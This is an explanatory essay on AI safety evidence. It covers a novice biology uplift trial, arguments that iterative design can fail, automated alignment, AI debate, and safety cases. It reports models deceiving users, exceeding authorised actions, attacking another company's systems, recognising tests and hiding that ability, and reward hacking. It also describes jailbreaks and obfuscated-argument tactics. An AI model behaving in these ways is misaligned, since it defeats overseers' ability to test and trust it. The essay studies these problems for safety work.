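By early 2025, AI systems were beating biologists on written tests. For example, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, which measures what AI systems can do. This raised the concern that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) investigated part of that concern in a real laboratory with harmless materials.

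The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading chatbots, with the chatbots' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers registered publicly before the trial began, was completing three core tasks. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

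| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and expert forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters were wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur about once in a million trials. The forecasters also overestimated the benefit of AI, which they put at 15 percentage points. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better.

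The trial could have missed a large benefit from AI because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had recruited enough people for the success rates they expected, but found out too late that the tasks were much harder than they had assumed.

Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. It passed the threshold when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less trustworthy because people chose whether to keep attending, and the two groups may have lost different kinds of people. The AI group also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers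 tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, but they chose that model after seeing how few people had succeeded.

Participants' impressions were a poor substitute for the measurements. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while people with AI came to think it had helped less. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

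A higher score on a written test had apparently not given novices the same advantage in the lab. This could be because they did not know which questions to ask or could not tell when an answer was wrong. The chatbots often suggested incorrect DNA sequences, which a trained biologist would have been more likely to notice.

In the post published by METR, one of the organisers writes that the trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable with developing some leading biology benchmarks (he estimates $0.4 million for one and $2.9 million for another). He found people scarcer than money, because the trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year. That is much longer than AI companies usually have between finishing a model and planning its release, which is a few weeks at most, and four leading models came out while the trial was running.

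He therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, rather than before every release, to check whether the faster benchmarks can be trusted. This only works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it doesn't work for a model whose weights have been published, because the company can't take them back. He also warns that a trial may underestimate the danger, since people will get better at using AI and others will build tools on top of it. The result comes from novices using the models of mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what novices could do with today's much stronger models.

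### From today's systems to more capable ones

Each of these experiments used a system that researchers could safely test. A company deciding whether to release a far more capable system has to rely partly on results from weaker ones. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that such results are likely to miss the worst dangers.

Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. If that process works for AI, Wentworth argues, humanity probably survives, because people can usually fix the problems they can see. So if AI does cause a global catastrophe, the process has probably failed somewhere. He concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the ways the process could fail.

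The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because somebody has to do the trying and fixing. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the process can work, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and a 30% chance that it can't, in which case the risk is 50%. The total risk is 3.5% + 15% = 18.5%, and most of it comes from the second case. But if better experiments would halve the first risk, they would remove 1.75 percentage points, while if work on the second case could cut that risk only by a tenth, it would remove 1.5. Where effort does the most good depends on how much it can reduce each risk as well as on how large each risk is.

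Wentworth's more important claim is that the process can fail in ways that repetition would never reveal. Two are well known among safety researchers. AI capabilities might jump too suddenly to allow a second attempt, or a model might behave well during tests to deceive its developers. He thinks some less dramatic failures are more robust.

One failure Wentworth describes is that training can hide a problem instead of fixing it. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, and the customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training a model on human approval has the same effect, because it removes the faults that people notice and leaves the rest. He considers the objection that organisations hide problems all the time and humanity is still here, and answers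 that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century capabilities.

The single-benchmark experiment on prompt injection is a small example of what he fears, since the score rose while the failure remained. The researchers could catch the failure because they had kept other benchmarks out of the training. That defence works only if the failure appears on those benchmarks, so a model that could recognise all of them as tests would defeat it.

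An experiment can also fail because the people running it don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator. It works perfectly and everyone builds one, but somebody later discovers that the design is easy to turn into a bomb. Experiments on how well it generates power would all have succeeded. Wentworth argues that asking the AI system what else to test doesn't solve the problem, and gives the example of a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it gives visions of distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right.

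The lord could burn a pinch of the powder at a safe distance. Wentworth accepts that an experiment could settle the question in principle, but points out that the lord would be mixing explosives on the instructions of someone he has no reason to trust. The disagreement is about whether small, safe tests predict what happens at full size. Small tests of the nuclear flasks mostly did predict this, and the engineers knew because they had also tested full-size flasks, but nobody can make that comparison for an AI system too dangerous to test.

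Some harms also take too long to appear during an experiment. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but had effects on people that took decades to become clear. Even the eight-week laboratory trial was slow by the standards of AI development.

Many researchers hope to avoid a large leap by having each generation of AI systems help to study the next. If the gap between generations stays small, the research needed to make the next one safe might always be within reach. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this plan could still end in disaster even if none of the systems is trying to sabotage the work.

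Physicists gave up the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, after experiments contradicted it, and their mistake harmed nobody. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers can't correct their mistakes this safely. Researchers can't release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and judge what those show about the danger. If they judge wrongly, they may find out only after releasing the system.

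Additional experiments may help less than they seem to if they share an assumption. If three experiments each have a 10% chance of missing a serious danger and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand times. But if they miss it exactly when one shared assumption is false, such as the assumption that the model doesn't recognise tests, all three will miss it 10% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to make this problem worse, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and can produce far more studies than people can compare.

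Some evidence suggests that small steps can work. Chen and colleagues applied the methods that their agents had developed on small models to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the methods still improved the held-out scores. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

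This supports the hope for steps of about that size. But the step was very small, since Sonnet 5 scored 156 on an index of general capability and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158. The early Opus 4.8 had also already received some safety-related training. And Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions on the same audit that produced the final 65%, so that figure isn't a held-out result.

Developers could get better evidence by publishing a prediction of how well a technique will work on the next model before they test it. A run of correct predictions across several generations would be much more convincing than a series of successes explained afterwards, and the novice trial showed how far off expert predictions can be. But such a record is only reassuring about the next model if nothing important has changed. A technique that has worked as predicted for five generations could fail on the sixth if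 that model is the first to recognise tests reliably. Developers would have to check for that ability separately, and the model might have a reason to hide it.

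## What does AI debate show about combining proof, demonstration and experiment?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, decides which wins. Researchers hope to use it to train AI systems on work that people can't check unaided. A person who can't tell whether a long program is safe may still be able to settle a dispute about one line, if one of the systems points out that the line is bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) supported the idea with a theorem, a small experiment and an informal demonstration. None of the three settled whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a claim the proposal depends on.

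### A theorem about perfect debaters

A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

For example, suppose two players, Alice and Bob, take turns choosing between two moves, and the game always ends after 100 moves with a win for one of them. Can Alice, who goes first, force a win? The tree of possible games has 2¹⁰⁰ endings, or about 10³⁰. A computer can search the tree with very little memory, because it only needs to store the line of play it is examining and which branches it has finished. But even if it checked a billion endings a second, the search would take longer than the age of the universe.

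A judge who can't search the game tree can still learn whether Alice can force a win by watching two perfect players play once. If she can, she will win whatever Bob does, and if she can't, Bob will stop her. The judge only has to check that the 100 moves were legal and see who won.

The theorem extends this to every problem in PSPACE. In a debate with one statement from each side, Alice's claim q is true if

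there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and H is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if Alice wins. Longer debates add more statements and replies. Computer scientists already knew that formulas of this kind, with polynomially many alternations, can express every problem in PSPACE, so the proof takes only a few lines.

Irving and colleagues also give an example in which the debaters make arguments. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice then states how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong, and Bob picks it. After 20 rounds of halving, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range up to a 100-digit number, the debate would take about 330 rounds, although no computer could count the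 primes in that range.

However, Bob can pick the false half only if he knows how many primes it contains. The theorem assumes he does, because it assumes perfect play, which requires unlimited computation. It also allows the judge to be chosen to suit each problem, whereas real judges come with their own abilities and prejudices. And it doesn't show that training would produce perfect debaters. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with people and real AI systems.

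### Six pixels and a photograph

The experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. Two programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, lie fixed in advance | Debate, lie can change |
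|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The researchers emphasise the third column, where the liar had to name a digit before the first move. They played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the honest program had to win all nine. This matches their idea of debate, in which each side commits to an answer, but it also lets the honest program choose different pixels to refute each lie. The last column is a closer comparison with random pixels, because in both cases a single set of pixels had to rule out all nine wrong digits. With four pixels, the gain there is about 11 points instead of 37.

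The experiment shows that competition between two programs can help a judge that sees very little of the evidence. It doesn't show that the honest side would win a debate in language, because neither program could lie about a pixel. The researchers also decided which program would be honest and trained neither of them. Both programs chose their moves by running 10,000 simulated continuations against the judge itself.

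For the demonstration, the researchers built a website where two people debated whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything and draw rectangles on a blank background for the judge, but each could reveal only one pixel. In the researchers' example, Alice says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle. Eventually they disagree about a particular pixel, and Alice reveals it.

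After playing informally, Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult if the players knew how to play. They gave no count of games or wins and did not compare the results with those of a judge who heard only one side. The demonstration made the idea much easier to understand, and it showed that an argument in ordinary language can narrow down to a fact that a judge can check. It is weak evidence that arguments usually narrow in this way, and the researchers warned that success with pictures of cats and dogs wouldn't show that debate works for complex moral questions.

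### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They fixed several problems by changing the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. Under the new rules, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the argument has developed since.

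They could not fix the *obfuscated arguments problem*. An obfuscated argument is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through only a few wrong steps, which neither debater can identify. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number. Halving worked in the prime-counting debate because Bob had unlimited computation, which he lacks here.

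Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge would probably notice something odd about that example, but their physics arguments were harder to spot. To build one, a debater chooses many subclaims, each of which would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent subclaims are all true is 1 in 1,024, so the debater almost certainly has some false claims to build on but doesn't know which they are.

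The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten steps at random will find the flaw 1% of the time. Rejecting every long argument wouldn't help, because honest arguments can be long too. In each of two honest physics arguments, less than half of the argument already contained about 30 claims.

Barnes and Christiano say that dishonest debaters could do this frequently, but they give examples rather than a success rate. The examples are enough to show that such arguments exist and can defeat an honest debater. The 2018 theorem is about debaters with unlimited computation, so the trials did not refute it, but they showed that it depends heavily on that assumption. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might need too much computation, and the trials showed that people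 could exploit this problem in ordinary language.

### Two theorems with different assumptions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves results for an honest debater with limited computation. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names one mistaken step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can win even if Alice has unlimited computation, because every step is written out and simple enough for a person to judge. To defend her claim about RSA-2048, Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which is impossible.

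The protocol avoids obfuscation by excluding the arguments that caused it. It covers only questions with a complete argument that the debaters can write out and a person with enough patience could check. An expert who knows an answer from long experience often can't produce such an argument.

Human judges also disagree with one another, so in another version Alice predicts their verdicts. Suppose she says that 75% of judges would find a serious flaw in a medical study. If Bob objects, judges examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The theorem assumes that small changes in the judges' answers can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. A number K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to those changes, and the number of human judgements needed depends on K but not on the length of the argument.

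A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires 192 × 150² × 4.6 judgements of the disputed step, or about 20 million. Better constants would probably reduce this number greatly, and the version the researchers checked in Lean uses different ones. That check covers only the deduction. The researchers leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

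*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that are too long to write out. Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob now gives a probability for each part instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a part to examine further, and she earns a reward only if she correctly says whether Bob's probability was too high or too low.

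Suppose one of 100 parts is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 99% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only one percentage point and Alice earns almost nothing.

Bob could give the same answer when all 100 parts are true. The theorem therefore requires the honest Alice to have a *stable* argument, so that he can't defeat honest arguments this way. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a small number. A chain of 100 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could mean that the conclusion is certainly false. But suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is only 4.

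If an honest Alice has no stable argument, she may lose even though her answer is right. Rejecting a right answer is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it could exclude a lot of useful work. For example, mathematical proofs often depend on every step, and the paper suggests having a computer check those separately.

The theorem establishes that a good Bob exists whose computation is comparable to Alice's. The proof constructs him with a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each round. This factor is about 262,000 for six parts and a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee applies to Alice's average reward across many questions, not to every verdict.

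The word "avoiding" in the title is therefore too strong, and the abstract more accurately describes the protocol as mitigating the problem. Three of the researchers later found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which came from how it defined stability. Theorists are still revising the rules, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol.

### Judges who lack information and judges who lack skill

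Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent. The early results were mixed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a long passage and the judge couldn't. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same kind of test, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further.

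In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues included mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On these problems, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

A judge who hasn't seen the passage lacks information, which a debater can supply by quoting the decisive sentence. The MNIST judge also lacked information, and each pixel gave it more. Other judges have the whole problem but lack the skill to solve it. An objection helps them only if they can tell whether it is correct. This case is harder and more important, because a person supervising a much more capable system will often have all the evidence but not know how to interpret it.

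Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a critic, another instance of the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, consultancy, the proposer chose its own answer and defended it without a critic. This is fairer to consultancy than assigning the consultant a false answer half the time, as many experiments do.

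The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 37.5%.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
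| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The debater was better than the judge at solving problems in every pair, so that advantage alone doesn't explain where debate helped. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters, and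 five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and one independent critique provided most of the benefit. This makes the experiment hard to cite in support of the theorems. In the prime-counting and prover-estimator debates, repeated rounds of argument narrow a large dispute to something the judge can check. The experiment supports adding a critic but provides little evidence about whether that narrowing works.

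Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. The 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. They answered before and after either reading an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5 or taking part in one with it. The researchers chose people so that about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

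| Judge | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but the group began well below 50%. If that low start was partly bad luck, a second round of guessing would have raised the score without any debate. Comparison with the consultancy group doesn't rule this out, because that group started higher. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, and a standard 95% interval for the difference in final accuracy runs from about 6 points worse with debate to 24 points better. Another group, who read debates before discussing them, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. That rise suggests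 the improvement is real, although it was not significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after debate, but the drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who plans to replace human judges with a cheap model would have to test debate with that model, because success with human judges wouldn't show that it works with the model.

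*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study, seems to point the other way. It reports that models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time with debate, against 70.1% for human judges. But it emphasises final accuracy, whereas the later study emphasises the change in accuracy after debate. In the table above, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were also more accurate than people after debate, even though only one of them improved. Final accuracy is therefore useful for choosing a judge, but deciding whether to hold a debate depends on how much it changes the judge's accuracy.

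### A safety case with missing steps

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe enough to use. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument depends on debate providing a trustworthy reward and on further assumptions about obfuscated arguments, convergence and exploration. Convergence means that training settles on good debating, and exploration means that the system tries a wide enough range of behaviour to learn what it should from the reward.

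| What the argument needs | Support from theorems | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts reward correct answers | Yes, for idealised judges | Mixed, with clear gains for some pairs on code and logic |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | For arguments written out in full, and on average where honest arguments are stable | Human trials exposed the problem but found no remedy |
| Training converges | None, since the theorems describe what good debaters would do | Some early results |
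| Training explores enough | None | None |

The theorems and experiments in the first row involve different kinds of judges. The theorems treat human judgement as the standard of truth, apart from random variation, so they don't cover questions on which most people are confidently wrong. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited people with mistaken beliefs, and even after a debate, more than 40% of the answers were wrong.

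No theorem shows that debate training converges. Irving and colleagues worried that both debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies because neither was telling any, and then lose as soon as their opponent started lying again. Most of the experiments can't test this because their debaters weren't trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is an exception. Its debaters were trained to argue about a story that the judge couldn't see. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Carro and colleagues call this the first evidence of that effect, but they also cite a study in which debaters trained on mathematics became more accurate and also learned to exploit the judge.

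Neither the theorems nor these experiments establish that training explores enough. Even a perfect judge can't penalise a kind of deception that the system never tries during training. A developer would also need evidence that a system trained to be honest in debates stays honest when doing other work.

The sketch concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques". Experiments could strengthen the second row fairly soon, because the prover-estimator theorem predicts where debate should succeed and where it should fail. Researchers could give debaters true and false conclusions, plant flaws that neither side can locate, and support half of the true conclusions with stable arguments and the other half with long chains of steps. If the theorem applies to real debates, judges should reject the false conclusions and accept the true ones with stable arguments, but often reject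 the true ones that depend on long chains. A single critique would be the baseline, since it did as well as a full debate on code and logic.

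## What standard of validation fits which claim?

The argument for debate that Buhl and colleagues sketched is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases come from industries where failures can be disastrous, and that discussion about writing them for the most advanced AI systems is still new. Anyone who writes a safety case has to say which claim each piece of evidence supports. Developers, governments and their critics disagree about how strong that evidence must be.

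### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common three-part format. The *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system, the *evidence* is a set of facts such as test results, and the *argument* is the reasoning from those facts to the claim.

For the imagined filter, the claim might be that a novice can't get working instructions for a poison gas from the chatbot. The evidence might be that 300 paid attackers tried for 3,000 hours and failed. The argument would be that a novice has less skill and patience than the attackers. A critic could accept the evidence and still reject the argument, because a novice can copy a jailbreak an expert posted online. The developer would then also need to argue that it finds and blocks published jailbreaks before many people use them.

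The argument is the easiest part to overlook. In one sample argument from Lee and colleagues, a system poses no unacceptable risk because it follows its developer's safety framework and no system that follows the framework poses such a risk. The logic is valid, but the second premise assumes nearly everything the developer needs to show. In another, a new version of a language model is safe because people used earlier versions safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks. That is reasonable for a small update, but a more capable model might be the first to recognise the benchmarks as tests.

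In a third sample, a system is accepted because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the organisation's limit is 0.25. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is then 0.18 + 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.26, so the data don't rule out a score above the limit.

Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven kinds. The examples below apply them to the filter.

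| Kind of evidence | Example for the filter | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Results of red teaming | Representative inputs, a repeatable procedure, coverage of the conditions of use |
| Comparative | The filter's score beside that of a word list | A fair comparator, the same scope, a statistically significant difference |
| Model-based | A calculated probability that a user gets a full recipe | Open assumptions, agreement with data, sensitivity to each assumption |
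| Expert-derived | Chemists' judgement of how useful a leaked answer is | A range of expertise, stated reasoning, stated uncertainty |
| Formal | The erase-and-check proof | A sound proof, and a match between the proved model and the running system |
| Operational | Logs and incident records after release | Recent, authentic records tied to a particular version |
| Mechanistic | An analysis of what inside the filter raises the score | Only the general criteria for all evidence |

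A demonstration has no category of its own. It counts as empirical evidence, usually of a poor kind, because the inputs that someone picks for a show are rarely representative. (Lee and colleagues do describe "demonstrative" arguments, but they mean arguments that several layers of protection together meet a standard.)

The last row is the weakest part of the scheme. A saliency map that only traces the edges of a bird could satisfy most of the general criteria, which are independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. A reviewer should also check whether the same analysis gives a different result on a null model.

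The scheme draws on a review of 112 studies, collected up to August 2025. About 40 explicitly used empirical evidence, and only six used mechanistic evidence. Lee and colleagues found three common weaknesses. Many safety cases claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. Many left out how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release.

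The lack of monitoring matters more for AI than for older technologies. Aircraft software stays fixed once regulators have certified it, but a firm that supplies a language model may change it without telling the companies that build on it. If the imagined filter protects such a model, every earlier test of the two together is out of date after the change.

### What companies and governments ask for

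In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The following month, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing well) on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* turned this into a general standard, proposing that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

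The guidelines are more specific about who checks the argument. According to the Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, someone other than the safety case's author must write a dissent report that identifies flaws in the case and separately estimates the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set levels of recognition that would block a run. It also notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

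A dissent report is a good way to catch weak premises like those in the sample arguments, if its writer has the time and standing to object. But the reviewers with vetoes all work for the company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi judged that the guidelines would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but didn't know whether they would be enough.

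Some evidence suggests that test results can now stop a product. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and more often went beyond what they had authorised. The tests compared the model with a named baseline, which many of the safety cases in the review lacked. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and from there to the public.

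These are OpenAI's own rules, which it can change. The legal requirements mostly concern a later stage. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models that only its employees use, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

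The California act is binding. The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the code, model evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result comes from what the researchers meant to test rather than a flaw in the set-up. An experiment on the filter could meet all three conditions and still show that the filter works badly, so the code's standard concerns the quality of the evidence more than the level of safety.

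The UK's AI Security Institute has published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, which would apply directly to the filter. A developer following them should state what the safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. As with OpenAI's guidelines, the developer has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. The principles are not legally binding.

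### Does a demonstration have to meet the same bar?

Some researchers who test AI models want evaluation to become a mature science, with agreed methods and estimates of error, before companies or governments base important decisions on it. They would ask whether each test measures the right quantity and how much to trust the result. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, raises the same two questions about company safety policies. She adds that the policies set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification and lack ways to hold developers accountable for wrongly rating a dangerous model as safe.

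A test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability is especially hard to trust, because the tester has tried only some set-ups but wants to conclude that no set-up would make the model do the dangerous thing. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's score, and a new prompting technique can draw out an ability that earlier testers missed.

One objection to the call for a science of evaluations is that governments can often make policy without one. If testers show a model designing a weapon, governments have a reason to act even if nobody knows the upper limit of what the model can do. On this view, testers should get very good at finding alarming cases quickly. The objectors also argue that aircraft are safe because engineers know the conditions in which they will fly, and suggest limiting the conditions in which AI systems operate.

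Supporters of stricter methods reply that people will treat the absence of an alarming demonstration as evidence of safety, especially when a company can't release its product until the tests find nothing. This seems right, and the strength of that evidence depends heavily on the quality of the search. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a search would find it 60% of the time if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15%. With a search that would find the ability 95% of the time, it would be about 2%.

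An alarming demonstration therefore doesn't have to meet the same standard as an evaluation. One authentic case proves that the ability exists, however haphazardly someone found it. But testers don't know in advance whether they will find a case, and finding nothing is informative only if the search was well planned. Testers can estimate how sensitive their search is by planting abilities in other models, much as the auditing games planted objectives, and counting how many they find.

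### Who should have to prove what?

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that it is safe before they build or release it. The paper cites nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to its core less than once in 10,000 years. It suggests that regulators set similar limits for AI, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major security threat.

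The paper's figures are only illustrations, but they show how hard such a standard would be to meet. They have no time period, so a developer couldn't tell whether the limit applied to a year or to the whole life of a model. No one can run 300,000 trials of a biological attack, so the developer would have to calculate the risk from its parts. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that someone seriously tries to use the chatbot for an attack, a 1 in 100 chance that the person gets past the filter, and a 1 in 100 chance that the chatbot's answers then turn a failed attack into a successful one. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. Tests of the filter can measure only the second figure, and if the third is really 1 in 10, the total is 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit.

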